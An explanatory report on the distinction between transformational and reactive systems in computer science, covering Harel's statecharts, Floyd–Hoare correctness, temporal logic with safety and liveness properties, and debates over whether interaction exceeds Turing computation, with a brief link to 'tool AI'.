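# Reactive and transformational systems in computer science, and what the distinction says about AI tools

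## Two kinds of program: those that finish and those that keep interacting

A transformational system is a program that takes an input, produces a final output and terminates. A reactive system is meant to keep interacting with its environment. The environment is everything outside the system, including people, that supplies its inputs or is affected by its outputs. A program that calculates a company's monthly payroll is transformational. The software that runs a telephone network is reactive because it is meant to keep connecting calls indefinitely, and an engineer would treat its stopping as a fault.

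The compiler is the stock example of a transformational system. It translates the code a programmer writes into instructions a processor can carry out. Given a source text, it produces a file of machine code or a list of errors, then stops. One can judge whether it did its job from the input and output alone. *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, Wooldridge and Ciancarini's survey of methods for building software agents, also uses the compiler as its classic case. The survey calls transformational systems "functional systems", a common synonym. Such a system takes an input x and returns some function f(x) of it.

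A compiler is transformational even when the program it produces is reactive. The program may be an autopilot that runs for twelve hours, but the compiler finishes in a few seconds.

### Where the distinction comes from

David Harel and Amir Pnueli, computer scientists at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, drew the distinction in this form in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, written in 1984 and published in 1985. They identified a broad class of systems, which they named reactive, as especially hard to describe satisfactorily.

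Harel had encountered the problem in aviation, while consulting one day a week for Israel Aircraft Industries, which was building a fighter. Harel (2009) recalled in *Statecharts in the Making* that the engineers knew in detail the algorithm for measuring the distance to a target, but struggled to tell him what happens when someone presses a certain button under certain circumstances. By the eighth or ninth such question, the air force had no answer either. The distance algorithm is a small transformational system that takes radar readings and returns a distance. The button's effect depends on the aircraft's mode, which in turn depends on what has happened earlier in the flight.

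In *Statecharts*, the paper that introduced his diagram notation for reactive systems, Harel (1987) argued that transformational systems can also be highly complex but are easier to specify. Good methods exist for breaking a transformation into smaller and smaller transformations, he wrote, and an input/output relation, the set of all pairs of an input and an acceptable final output, is usually enough to specify the whole. This relation is not always a function, because one input may have several acceptable outputs. Two compilers, for example, can turn the same source text into different machine code and both be right. A specification of a reactive system has to describe the allowed sequences of events, with inputs and outputs mixed together and sometimes with timing, and Harel thought that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to do this. His examples of reactive systems were telephones,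 cars, communication networks, operating systems, missiles and avionics, and the part of ordinary software that deals with its user.

Pnueli illustrated the contrast with two pictures in his 1997 Turing Award lecture, whose slides are reproduced in *Time for Time* (Emerson, 2010). One shows a transformational system as a black box with one input, x, and one output, y. The box is black because the specification doesn't depend on what is inside. *Specifying Biological Systems as Reactive Systems* (Pnueli, 2007) gives the example of a program that adds up the first x odd numbers, 1 + 3 + … + (2x − 1). Its entire specification is y = x². A program that goes round a loop x times meets this specification, and so does a program that multiplies x by itself once. For x = 4 both return 16, so a user who sees only the output cannot tell which program produced it.

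Pnueli compared a reactive system to a green cactus. He put a question mark after the phrase in 1997, and it was still there ten years later. The comparison presumably refers to the spines: a reactive system interacts with its surroundings at many points and keeps doing so, so no single input x and output y can describe the interaction. Pnueli concluded that engineers must specify and verify such systems through their behaviours. A behaviour is the sequence of states or events that one run of a system produces, possibly without end.

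Leslie Lamport, who did much of the early work on concurrent programs (programs in which several processes run at once), concluded in *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs* (1993) that the real leap in difficulty was from functional to reactive systems, and he credited Harel and Pnueli with seeing this. Researchers had expected the big step to be from one process to many. Lamport argued that when several processes together compute one output from one input, the methods for sequential programs still apply if each process works on its own share without communicating. If the processes interact, one has to treat the program as a reactive system, even though its whole purpose is to turn one input into one output. Pnueli (1990) likewise argued that, whatever the complete system is for, each component of a concurrent program has to be studied in terms of its interaction with the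 rest. Whether a system is transformational therefore depends partly on where one draws its boundary.

### How to specify a program that finishes

The classic method for specifying transformational programs goes back to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the 1960s. According to Lamport, Floyd introduced the modern, two-part notion of correctness for a sequential program.

The correctness of a program that is meant to finish has two parts, partial correctness and termination. A precondition is a statement that must be true when the program starts, and a postcondition is one that must be true when it ends. The program is partially correct if the postcondition holds at the end of every run that starts with the precondition true and finishes. Hoare wrote this as P{S}Q, where P is the precondition, S is the program and Q is the postcondition. His formula does not cover termination, the separate claim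 that the program does end.

A small program for dividing 17 by 5 has all of these parts. It subtracts 5 repeatedly, keeping track of the number of subtractions, q (the quotient), and what is left, r (the remainder). It starts with q = 0 and r = 17. As long as r is at least 5, it subtracts 5 from r and adds 1 to q.

| Passes completed | q | r | 5q + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 |
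| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 |

The precondition is that the dividend x and the divisor y are whole numbers, with x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is that the quotient q and the remainder r satisfy x = yq + r, with 0 ≤ r < y. For x = 17 and y = 5, the only whole numbers that fit are q = 3 and r = 2.

The proof of partial correctness is in the last column. The equation 17 = 5q + r is true at the start, when q is 0 and r is 17. Each pass subtracts 5 from r and adds 5 to 5q, so the equation is still true when the loop ends. The loop ends only when r is below 5, and r is never negative because the program subtracts 5 only when r is at least 5. Together, these facts establish the whole postcondition. A statement that every pass leaves true, such as 17 = 5q + r, is called an invariant. Finding the right invariant takes some thought, but the rest is school arithmetic. Lamport thinks the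 method works roughly because it turns reasoning about programs into everyday mathematics.

Nothing so far shows that the program stops. Floyd proved that programs stop by using a variant, an expression whose value is a natural number that gets smaller with every pass of the loop. Here r is a variant, since it takes the values 17, 12, 7, 2. A natural number cannot decrease forever, so the loop has to end.

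Dividing by zero shows why the two halves need separate proofs. Subtracting 0 leaves r at 17, r never drops below the divisor, and the loop runs for ever. Yet the program remains partially correct for this input, in an empty way: partial correctness is a claim about the final state, and there is no final state to violate it. It is the termination proof that breaks down, because r no longer falls, and this is the reason for the clause "y is greater than zero" in the precondition. (In the vocabulary that researchers later used for reactive systems, partial correctness is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, and termination is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens.)

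The specification sets no limit on running time. Dividing 10¹⁸ by 1 with the same loop takes 10¹⁸ passes, which is about 32 years at a billion passes a second, but the program is still correct.

### What has to hold still

Wooldridge and Ciancarini start from the same model, but they want software that pursues goals. In their view an ordinary procedure already does this, because the postcondition is the goal and the procedure is a recipe for reaching it. But they find that the model makes two assumptions its users rarely state. The first is that the environment does not change while the procedure runs. If a change makes the precondition false partway through, the procedure's behaviour may be undefined, and often it will crash. The second is that the goal stays valid until the procedure ends. If the reason for running the procedure has gone, there is no point in continuing, but the procedure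 has no step that checks for this.

Both assumptions are nearly always safe for a compiler. In *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, a set of University of Liverpool lecture slides, Williams uses the compiler as the example of a program that has a fixed environment and so can execute "blindly", without having to account for its own success or failure.

The compiler itself, though, does nothing to keep its environment fixed. Suppose that a programmer saves a corrected source file during a compilation. If the compiler has already read the old file, it will correctly translate a text that nobody wants any more, so the goal has lapsed. If the project has many files and the compiler has read only some of them, the environment has changed during the run, and the compiler may combine old files with new ones and produce code that matches neither version. Programmers hardly notice either problem, since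 a compilation is short, few people can change the files during it, and running it again fixes the result. Whether the assumptions hold therefore depends on how long the program runs and who else has access to the things it works on, so the same code could be safe in one setting and unsafe in another.

Wooldridge and Ciancarini expect trouble in domains that are too complex to observe completely, that more than one agent can change, or that involve uncertainty. There they want a program to detect relevant events and drop a plan that no longer makes sense, but not to react so constantly that it never stays with a goal long enough to reach it. They consider this balance hard to strike, and the problem of building it into software essentially open.

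### Who sets the pace

Synchronous programming is a style of programming for control software, with languages such as Esterel, Lustre and Signal that French groups developed in the 1980s. Its researchers keep the transformational class and split the remaining systems according to what sets their pace. Both kinds interact continuously with their environment, but an interactive system does so at its own speed, while a reactive system, in this narrower sense of the word, does so at a speed the environment imposes.

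An operating system is interactive by this test. Ngo (2016), in *Reactive and Synchronous Reactive Programming*, describes a user who picks a menu item and has to wait for the operating system to complete the task before the next screen appears. An aircraft, however, keeps moving while its control software computes. A correction to the wing flaps that comes after the gust has passed is wrong even if its numbers are right, and the 32-year division would not count as correct here in any useful sense.

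The environment can set a program's pace even when inputs arrive slowly. A greenhouse controller that receives one temperature reading every ten minutes has plenty of time to process each one, but the greenhouse still sets the pace, because the next reading comes whether or not the controller has finished with the last.

Harel and Pnueli both classed operating systems as reactive, while the synchronous school classes them as interactive. Harel and Pnueli use "reactive" more broadly, for any system whose role is to keep interacting, whether the system or its environment sets the pace. From here on, this report uses "reactive" in that broad sense and treats pace as a separate question.

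### Other meanings of "reactive"

Agent theory, the study of software that acts on someone's behalf, uses "reactive" in a related but narrower sense. Wooldridge and Ciancarini list reactivity as one of four properties of an agent, along with autonomy, pro-activeness and social ability. An agent is reactive in their sense if it perceives its environment and responds to changes in a timely way. A system with only this property could be a lookup table that matches each stimulus to a response. Williams defines a reactive system as one that maintains an ongoing interaction with its environment and responds to changes in time for the response to be useful. The first half of this definition is almost word for word Harel and Pnueli's, and the second half adds a deadline.

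Both sources then contrast reactivity with pro-activeness, which means taking the initiative rather than only responding to events. Much writing on chatbots keeps only this contrast. In that writing, a "reactive" assistant acts only when someone prompts it, and a "proactive" one starts things without being asked.

Harel and Pnueli meant nearly the opposite. In their terms, a program that waits for one prompt, answers it and stops is transformational. Their reactive systems can also act without being asked. The running example in Harel's 1987 paper is his own wristwatch, a Citizen with two alarms and an hourly chime. It beeps on the hour even if nobody has touched a button since the day before. Harel's definition explicitly allows for this by including internal stimuli as well as external ones.

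The software industry uses "reactive" in another sense. *The Reactive Manifesto 2.0* reserves the word for systems that are responsive, resilient, elastic and message driven, all desirable qualities in large online services. Most such services are also reactive in Harel and Pnueli's sense, but a badly built service can be reactive in that sense without having any of the four qualities.

### Tool AI and four questions

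Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the term "tool AI" for an AI that computes and reports an answer and leaves any action to a person. Such an AI appears to be a transformational system, since it turns a question into an answer as a compiler turns source text into machine code.

Whether the likeness holds for a given system is a matter of detail, and four questions bring the detail out. The answers need not all point the same way. A program that plays one game of chess against a person ends by itself, yet its moves have to meet moves that nobody knew when it started. For the compiler they do all point the same way:

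1. Does the system end by itself? The compiler does, when it has written out the last of the machine code or has given up on an error.
2. Can an input/output relation settle what counts as correct? It can. A source text and a file of machine code form an acceptable pair if the code does what the text prescribes.
3. Where is its state kept, that is, whatever has to carry over from one step to the next? A simple compiler builds up tables of names and types in memory during the run and loses them at the end, so the next run starts again from the source text.
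4. Who sets the pace? The compiler does, and the programmer waits for it.

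## Aircraft control software: why an endless system needs a different specification

The software that controls a fighter aircraft differs from a compiler on all four questions. It runs until someone cuts the power. Between button presses, it keeps its state in memory, including the current mode and any target the radar has locked on to. The pilot and the moving aircraft set its pace. And no input/output relation can define its correct behavior.

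### Two thousand pages about one aircraft

Harel began consulting for Israel Aircraft Industries on the Lavi fighter in December 1982. The electronics team had described the aircraft's intended behaviour in two volumes of structured prose, each 900 to 1,000 pages long. When he asked what a certain button on the stick did, the engineers looked it up and read him the answer. He then asked if this was still true with an infrared missile locked on a ground target, and they found a different answer in the other volume. After five or six such questions, they had to call the air force.

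Someone would end up deciding how the aircraft behaved even where the air force had no answer. Harel worried that a junior programmer working on some remote part of the code might make that decision without noticing. Some subcontractors refused to work from the two volumes at all because they could not understand them.

Harel found the same trouble in the specification of a chemical plant, which ran to about 700 pages. Around page 10, the system was to send the operator a message whenever it gave the signal "hot". Around page 150, the temperature also had to be above 60 degrees for the message to be sent. Around page 650, the system was to display a message at maximum temperature "unless no operator is on the site except when" the temperature was below 60. Harel had trained as a logician, but he never worked out whether the last rule agreed with either of the others. Three people had evidently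 written the rules, each for a different purpose.

When Harel kept asking the Lavi's engineers about the aircraft's behaviour, they could answer many of his questions. But they had organised their knowledge by subject (radar, flight control, communications), and a button press can involve all of these at once.

### What statecharts added

The engineers described behavior in terms of modes. They would say, for example, that pressing a certain button in air-ground mode takes the aircraft into air-air mode, but only if the radar has not locked on to a ground target. Computer scientists have a standard notation for such descriptions, the state machine, which consists of a set of states and a set of rules of the form "when event E occurs in state A, and condition C is true, go to state B". In a diagram, the states are boxes and the rules are arrows. Arrows labeled with the same button can lead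 from different boxes to different places, so the diagram can show how the effect of pressing a button depends on the mode.

An ordinary state diagram quickly gets too large because it needs a box for every combination of states. Ten devices that can each be on or off need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boxes. Harel first tried a notation based on logic, then a structured text with states inside states. He drew small diagrams in the margin to explain the text, and eventually realised that everyone at the table was arguing over the diagrams and ignoring the text. He made the diagrams the specification and named them statecharts.

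In his 1987 paper, Harel summed up statecharts as state diagrams plus depth, orthogonality and broadcast communication. Depth means that a box can contain other boxes, and an arrow that leaves the outer box applies to everything inside it. In one of his examples, pulling the yellow handle ejects the seat in all airborne states. A statechart shows this rule with a single arrow from the box "airborne", while a flat diagram needs one arrow for each airborne state, and somebody may forget one.

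Orthogonality represents independence by dividing a box into parts with a dashed line. The system is simultaneously in one state from each part, so the ten devices now need 20 small boxes instead of 1,024. An event may change the state in one part or in several at once. Broadcast makes what happens in each part visible to all the others, so a rule about the flight mode can include a condition about the radar.

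A statechart can also make the next state depend on past ones. Harel's wristwatch, for example, goes back to whichever display it was showing before the alarm went off. The chart shows this with a special arrow into a group of states, which means that the system enters the state in that group it visited last.

Any statechart can be flattened into an ordinary state diagram with one box per combination of states, so statecharts can't describe any system that an ordinary state machine can't. Their advantage is that people can read them and look things up in them. To find out what a button does, an engineer finds the boxes that the aircraft is currently in and looks for an arrow with the button's name that leaves any of them, or any box around them, and whose condition is true. If there is no such arrow, pressing the button has no effect. If two such arrows lead to incompatible places, the specification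 contains a contradiction. The engineer can therefore find an answer even for circumstances that nobody thought about, although it may be the wrong one. According to Harel, an air force pilot who had never seen a state diagram walked in on a session late in 1983, studied the statechart on the blackboard for a couple of minutes, and correctly told the team that one arrow went to the wrong place.

Harel also wanted a computer to be able to run the diagrams. In 1983, no tool for developing such systems could run its models. He founded a company with Pnueli and two other colleagues in 1984, and by 1986 they had a tool, Statemate, that engineers could leave to "fly the aircraft" overnight under programmed circumstances. Running a diagram requires an exact meaning for every arrow, and the early work was weaker on this point. Tony Hoare wrote to Harel in 1984 that the language "badly needs a semantics".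 It was unclear, for example, whether an event produced in one step takes effect within that step or only in the next. Harel's 1987 paper with Pnueli and others on the meaning of statecharts gave a different answer from Statemate, and a later survey counted about twenty versions of what a statechart means.

### Two ways to add 2

A statechart describes what a system does while it runs. A very small example shows that a reactive system's specification needs this description, even though a compiler's does not.

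One program adds 1 to x twice, and another adds 2 in a single step. Both take x from any number n to n + 2, so they have the same input/output relation.

Now suppose that another process sets x to 0 once, at any moment, and that every assignment is indivisible, meaning that nothing else can happen during it.

| When the other process sets x to 0 | Final x, adding 1 twice | Final x, adding 2 once |
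|---|---|---|
| Before the first addition | 2 | 2 |
| Between the two additions | 1 | no such moment |
| After the last addition | 0 | 0 |

The first program can end at 0, 1 or 2, and the second only at 0 or 2. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the programs' input/output relations, because they are identical. The results differ because x is briefly 1 in the first program. That intermediate value has no visible effect when the program runs alone, but it becomes part of the program's behavior once something else can access x.

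The methods of Floyd and Hoare fail at the same point. To prove that the first program ends with x equal to 2, one shows that x is 0 at the start, 1 after the first addition and 2 after the second. Lamport describes how Susan Owicki and David Gries extended such proofs to several processes by also requiring a check that no step of another process can make any of these statements false. Here the other process sets x to 0, which makes "x is 1" false, so the proof fails. It works with weaker statements, that x is 0 at the start, 0 or 1 after the first addition, and 0, 1 or 2 at the end, because setting x to 0 leaves them all true. For the program that adds 2 at once, the corresponding statements are "x is 0" before the addition and "x is 0 or 2" after it.

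This works, but the proof is now about what stays true during the run, whereas the original method needed the statement in the middle only as a stepping stone. It's also laborious, because the number of checks for a program of n statements grows as n², while Floyd's method needs about n. Lamport wrote in 1993 that he knew of no case in which anyone had used the approach to verify code that people ran.

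The assumption that assignments are indivisible also matters. Many processors add 2 to x by reading x, adding 2 to the copy and writing the result back. If x starts at 5 and the other process sets it to 0 between the reading and the writing, x ends at 7 and the reset is lost. If the addition is indivisible, x can only end at 0 or 2. So a specification also has to define what counts as one step, and in 1977 Pnueli left this choice to the person who describes the program.

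The example supports Lamport's lesson that the main step is from functional to reactive systems, even for a program with one input and one output. From outside, the adding program and the resetting process together take in one value of x, return one value and stop. But we cannot work out the pair's input/output relation from those of its two parts, because it also depends on how they interact. We therefore have to treat the pair as reactive.

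In an aircraft, the pilot and the weather act as the other process, changing things in the middle of nearly everything the software does.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Lamport replaces the input/output relation with a set of behaviours, the runs that the specification allows. This set is usually infinite, and each run of a system that never stops is infinite too, so engineers need a compact way to describe the set. Pnueli proposed temporal logic for this purpose in 1977.

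Pnueli took temporal logic, a logic of statements whose truth changes with time, from philosophy. Emerson credits the philosopher Arthur Prior with inventing it and notes that Prior had speculated about using it to describe how digital computers work. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Pnueli objected that the classical approach to correctness had considered only programs with a distinct beginning and end, and had ignored operating systems and similar programs, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". He suggested that correctness for an operating system might mean that whenever a request arrives, the system will grant it at some later time.

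Temporal logic adds two operators to ordinary logic. In Lamport's version, a formula is true or false of a behaviour, which is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. Each state consists of the values of all the program's variables at one moment.

- A plain statement such as x = 2 is true of the behaviour if it is true in the first state, s₀.
- □F, read "always F", is true if F is true from every position onwards: of s₀, s₁, s₂, …, of s₁, s₂, s₃, …, and so on.
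- ◇F, read "eventually F", is true if F is true from at least one position onwards. It means the same as "not always not F".

A program satisfies a formula if every one of its behaviours does. Pnueli's rule about requests becomes □(request ⇒ ◇grant), which means that whenever there is a request, a grant comes at that moment or later.

These definitions assume that a behaviour never ends, but many programs stop. Lamport deals with this by repeating the last state for ever. Once a program has stopped its variables keep their values, so the added copies describe nothing false, and "always" and "eventually" then need no special rule for the end of a run. The two adding programs, alone and with the other process, have behaviours such as these:

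| Values of x | Always even | Eventually 2 | Eventually always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, … (add 1 twice, alone) | no | yes | yes |
| 0, 2, 2, 2, … (add 2, alone) | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, … (add 1 twice, reset in the middle) | no | no | no |
| 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, … (add 2, reset at the end) | yes | yes | no |

The property "always even" distinguishes the two programs even when each runs alone, which no input/output relation can do. The last column describes the final value, because when a program ends at 2, its x is eventually 2 and stays there.

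The same convention lets temporal logic describe the division program. The two halves of the program's correctness become two formulas. The first is that always, if the program has finished, the postcondition is true. The second is that the program eventually finishes. With a divisor of 0, the first formula is true and the second is false. Temporal logic can therefore specify a transformational system too, as a special case in which the program only has to finish with the right result.

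A specification that depends on every state could easily be too strict. Lamport's example is a clock that shows hours and minutes, with the behaviour 11:23, 11:24, 11:25. A clock that also shows seconds should satisfy the same specification, but if we ignore the seconds, its behaviour is 11:23, 11:23, 11:23 and so on, with each state repeated many times. Lamport concluded that adding or removing a finite number of repeated states should never change whether a behaviour is acceptable. "Always" and "eventually" meet this condition, but many operators that researchers added later, such as "in the next state", do not.

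The two operators don't specify how long anything takes. "Eventually" could mean ten milliseconds or ten years. Pnueli raised the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, but set it aside to deal with the simpler cases first.

### Two processes and one semaphore

Most requirements on a reactive system are either safety properties (something bad never happens) or liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Pnueli's Turing lecture contains a small example with one of each.

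Two processes share something that only one of them may use at a time, for instance a screen in the cockpit. Each process is in one of three states. In N it does other work, in T it waits for access, and in C it runs its critical section, the part of its code that uses the screen. A semaphore, a shared whole number y that starts at 1, controls access. A process in T waits until y is greater than 0, then subtracts 1 and enters C. The test and the subtraction form one indivisible step. When the process leaves C, it adds 1 to y.

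The safety property, □¬(C₁ ∧ C₂), is that the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. The liveness property, □(T₁ ⇒ ◇C₁) for process 1 and likewise for process 2, is that whenever a process is trying to enter its critical section, it eventually does.

One can prove the safety property with an invariant, much as in the division program. The number of processes in their critical sections, plus y, is always 1. This is true at the start, when no process is in its critical section and y is 1. A process that enters raises the number of processes inside by 1 and lowers y by 1, and a process that leaves does the opposite. If both were inside, y would be −1, but no process subtracts from y unless y is greater than 0. The system can therefore reach eight of the nine combinations of N, T and C for two processes, all except (C₁, C₂).

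Now let y start at 0 instead of 1. Both processes ask for access and wait for a number that never rises. The behaviour is (N₁, N₂), (T₁, N₂), (T₁, T₂), (T₁, T₂), and so on for ever. The safety property is true, because the two are certainly never inside together. The liveness property is false, because process 1 is trying and never gets in. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, use a system of this kind, in which no process ever enters, as their warning about incomplete specifications. An engineer who writes down only the obvious requirement, that two processes must not use the screen at once, has to accept it as correct. (The processes do have to ask. If both stayed in N for ever, the liveness property would be true as well, since it promises access only to a process that is trying.)

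Even with y starting at 1, the liveness property needs a further assumption. Suppose that both processes are waiting and process 1 gets in. It leaves, asks again, gets in again, and repeats this forever, while process 2 stays in T. Every step in this run is legal. Excluding such runs requires assuming that the scheduler is fair, and Lamport distinguishes two strengths of this assumption. Under weak fairness, a step that remains possible without interruption must eventually happen. This does not guarantee that process 2 gets in, because its step into the critical section becomes impossible every time process 1 enters. Under strong fairness, a step that becomes possible again and again must eventually happen, even if it is impossible in between. Process 2 then gets in, as long as process 1 always leaves its critical section.

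If y starts at 2, a process that wants to enter always can, but both processes can be inside at the same time.

| Starting value of y | Never both inside | Everyone who tries gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | yes, with strong fairness |
| 2 | no | yes, with weak fairness |

Pnueli showed in 1977 that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a system with a finite number of states meets a requirement of the form "whenever p, eventually q". The procedure deletes every state in which q is true, then looks for an endless path that starts from a state where p is true and that fair scheduling would allow. For process 2, it deletes the states with C₂. The remaining states include the loop (N₁, T₂), (T₁, T₂), (C₁, T₂), which is the run in which process 2 waits for ever. The requirement holds if and only if the fairness assumption rules out this loop.

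The two kinds of property also call for different evidence. A system breaks a safety property at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment is proof. No finite recording can prove that a system has broken a liveness property like the one above, since the process may still get in later. Manna and Pnueli point out that the proofs also differ. To prove safety, one shows that the property is true at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove liveness, one needs some measure of the distance to the good event and must show that it reaches zero, as Floyd did with his variant for termination. Termination is the only liveness property that matters in a program meant to stop, but a system that keeps running may have many, including requirements that something happen infinitely often, such as a telephone exchange always becoming ready for another call.

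Manna and Pnueli like specifications that are lists of properties, because one can add, drop or check each property separately and a list does not commit the programmer to a particular design. A statechart constrains the design more. Lamport saw this as the usual drawback of specifying a system by an abstract program, because programmers tend to take the program too literally. However, nobody can be sure that a list of properties is complete.

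The ejection seat shows how easily a list of required properties can be incomplete. "The seat never fires unless someone has pulled the handle" is a safety property, but a seat that never fires satisfies it. Adding the liveness property "whenever someone pulls the handle, the seat eventually fires" rules out that seat, but still allows one that fires an hour later. The pilot needs a deadline, say half a second. The deadline makes the requirement a safety property again, because once half a second has passed after the pull without an ejection, the requirement has already been violated.

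## A car that drives itself home: whether interaction reduces to a function

One can write any reactive system as a function, even the software of a fighter aircraft. This looks like a serious objection to the distinction between reactive and transformational systems, because "reactive" may then be only a way of describing a program, and an autopilot may differ less from a compiler than it seems to. The rewriting is easiest to follow on a system much smaller than an aircraft.

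### A vending machine as a function

A vending machine releases a drink after the second coin and has a refund button that gives back a single coin. Inserting a coin sometimes produces a drink and sometimes nothing, so the machine's output is not a function of the latest input alone.

Adding the state solves this. A step function takes the current state and one input and gives the next state and one output. The vending machine has two states, and its step function fits in four rows:

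| State | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coin | coin | one coin | nothing |
| one coin | coin | no coin | drink |
| no coin | refund | no coin | nothing |
| one coin | refund | no coin | coin back |

Each use of the table is a small transformational computation that ends immediately. The whole machine consists of the table, a starting state ("no coin") and a rule to keep using the table as long as the power is on.

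One can also remove the state. Start with no coin, apply the step function to all the inputs so far in order, and keep only the last output. This gives a history function, h, from the whole history of inputs to the latest output:

- h(coin) = nothing
- h(coin, coin) = drink
- h(coin, refund) = coin back
- h(coin, refund, coin) = nothing
- h(coin, refund, coin, coin) = drink

The value of h is a drink exactly when the history ends in an unbroken run of coins and the length of that run is even.

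The conversion also works in the other direction. For any history function h, the state can be the history itself, with each step adding the new input to the list and applying h. Chat programs keep their state in roughly this form. Storing the whole history would be wasteful for the vending machine, which would hold a million entries after a million coins when one bit is enough. One bit is enough because two histories can share a state if they lead to the same outputs from then on, whatever the customers do next. For example, after either (coin, coin) or (coin, refund), the next coin produces nothing and the one after that produces a drink.

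This construction also works for complex machines. If a system has several possible outputs at a step, as when a telephone network can route a call in several ways, the step function becomes a relation, but the rest of the construction is unchanged.

Even researchers who think interaction is fundamentally new accept that each step can be described as a function. In *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation*, Goldin and Wegner (2002) describe a database as an algorithmic mapping from its contents and a query to its new contents and an answer. But they deny that an ongoing service, with users who come and go, is algorithmic. Their main example is a car that drives itself home.

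### The car and the videotape

A car has to drive itself across town from work to home. Its output is a series of signals to the controls over time. Dina Goldin and Peter Wegner, computer scientists then at the University of Connecticut and Brown University, ask what its input should be.

If the program must have all its input before it starts, as a compiler does, it needs a map with every pothole and even every grain of sand, because very small things can affect the car's course. The map must also include the weather, since wind pushes the car and moves the sand, and the future movements of every driver and pedestrian who might come near. Goldin and Wegner consider it a form of fatalism to assume that anyone could calculate these movements in advance. Yet the problem is solvable if the car has a camera and works out each signal as it goes.

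They add that replacing the camera with a videotape of the road, recorded beforehand, will usually give a wrong result. A toy version of the car makes the reason exact. Once a second, a controller reads the car's distance from the centre of the lane and steers back by half that distance. Yesterday, a gust pushed the car 40 cm to the right during the first second. Today, an equally strong gust comes from the other side. The table gives the car's position in centimetres, with the right-hand side positive:

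| After second | Yesterday, camera | Today, camera | Today, yesterday's tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −40 | −40 |
| 2 | 20 | −20 | −60 |
| 3 | 10 | −10 | −70 |
| 4 | 5 | −5 | −75 |

The controller computes the same function in all three columns, and it needs no memory to do so. With the tape, it reads yesterday's positions (0, 40, 20 and 10) and steers 0, 20, 10 and 5 cm to the left. Each response is correct for the position it read, but today the car needed to go right.

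The history function covers only half of what happens on the road. Write i₁, i₂, … for the inputs and o₁, o₂, … for the outputs. Then

oₙ = h(i₁, …, iₙ)

iₙ₊₁ = e(o₁, …, oₙ)

where e stands for the environment's response to what the car has done so far. The tape breaks the second line, because the inputs no longer depend on the outputs. If somebody did know e, they could calculate the whole drive in advance by alternating between the two lines, and the car together with its surroundings would be a transformational system. Goldin and Wegner's argument about pedestrians is, in effect, that nobody knows e.

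So the rewriting preserves the machine's response to every possible history but not the information about which histories will occur. For example, a working vending machine rarely receives the history (coin, coin, refund), because the customer has taken the drink and left, but a machine that has run out of drinks receives it often.

The function h also may not give a final output. The drive home is finite, but the vending machine's service has no last step, so none of the values h has for finite histories is final. One solution is to treat the endless sequence of inputs as a single input and the endless sequence of outputs as a single output. Some programming languages support this with lazy lists, whose items the program fetches only when it needs them. This is legitimate, but nobody can wait for an endless output to finish and then compare it with a postcondition. Also, a machine can compute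 a function on endless sequences step by step only if the first n outputs depend on no inputs after the first n.

The function h also leaves out time. If the second coin drops while the machine is still processing the first, h still gives a drink for (coin, coin), but a real machine may miss the second coin. An engineer who anticipates this problem can add clock ticks to the list of inputs.

### Does interaction add computing power?

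Wegner made a much stronger claim in 1997, that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. His target was the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of rules and a tape of unlimited length, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Turing's thesis is that whenever there is an effective method for obtaining the values of a mathematical function, a Turing machine can compute the function. (An effective method is one that a person could follow mechanically, without insight.)

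In their chapter of *Interactive Computation* (Goldin, Smolka and Wegner, 2006), Goldin and Wegner accept this thesis. They reject the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything that any computer can compute, which they call the Strong Church-Turing thesis and trace to theorists of the 1960s. They compare an algorithm to a sales contract, which delivers an output in exchange for an input, and an interactive system to a marriage contract, which covers behaviour in all circumstances for as long as both parties live. A Turing machine can't drive a car home because it has to have its complete input before it starts.

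Goldin and Wegner are right that the textbook definition of a Turing machine excludes input that arrives during the run, but lifting this restriction does not require a new kind of machine. *Challenges On The Interactive Nature of Computing*, a blog post (crguezl, 2021), poses an exercise in which an ordinary Turing machine has to add 3 and 4, written as 111X1111X, but the symbols appear on its input tape at unknown times while it runs. In one short solution, the machine waits while the cell under the reading head is blank, copies each 1 to the output tape and moves on, moves past the first X, and halts at the second. The output is 1111111. These are ordinary Turing machine rules, and the only change is that someone else may write on the input tape during the run.

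Their formal support for Wegner's claim is the persistent Turing machine, which has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape. In one macrostep it reads an input string, runs an ordinary Turing machine computation to its end and writes an output string. The work tape keeps its contents for the next macrostep. *Reactive Turing Machines* (2011) writes a macrostep as an arrow from the old contents of the work tape to the new, labelled with the input and the output. This is the step function again, with the contents of the work tape as the state, except that a macrostep may run for ever and never give an output.

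Goldin and Wegner compare this machine with an "amnesic" one, which erases its work tape after every macrostep. An amnesic machine can square each number it receives, because the answer depends only on that number, but it cannot run the vending machine, because it keeps no record of earlier coins. Persistent machines can therefore produce sequences of inputs and outputs that amnesic machines cannot. Since amnesic machines already extend Turing machines with a stream of inputs, Goldin and Wegner conclude that persistent machines are also more expressive than Turing machines.

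The comparison with amnesic machines is sound, but it is a result about memory. An ordinary Turing machine given the whole list of coins and refunds can calculate the latest output of any deterministic persistent machine whose macrosteps end, by running the macrosteps in order. *Computation Environments, An Interactive Semantics for Turing Machines* (*Computation Environments* (2012)) describes the difference well, saying that persistent machines extend computing to "computable nonfunctions over histories rather than noncomputable functions over strings". The vending machine's output is computable, though it depends on earlier inputs as well as the current coin.

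Critics have made this point since the beginning. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, replied that Turing machines can compute every function that interaction machines can. Goldin and Wegner answered that modeling interaction requires memory as well as a stream of inputs. That is true, but memory doesn't make an uncomputable function computable.

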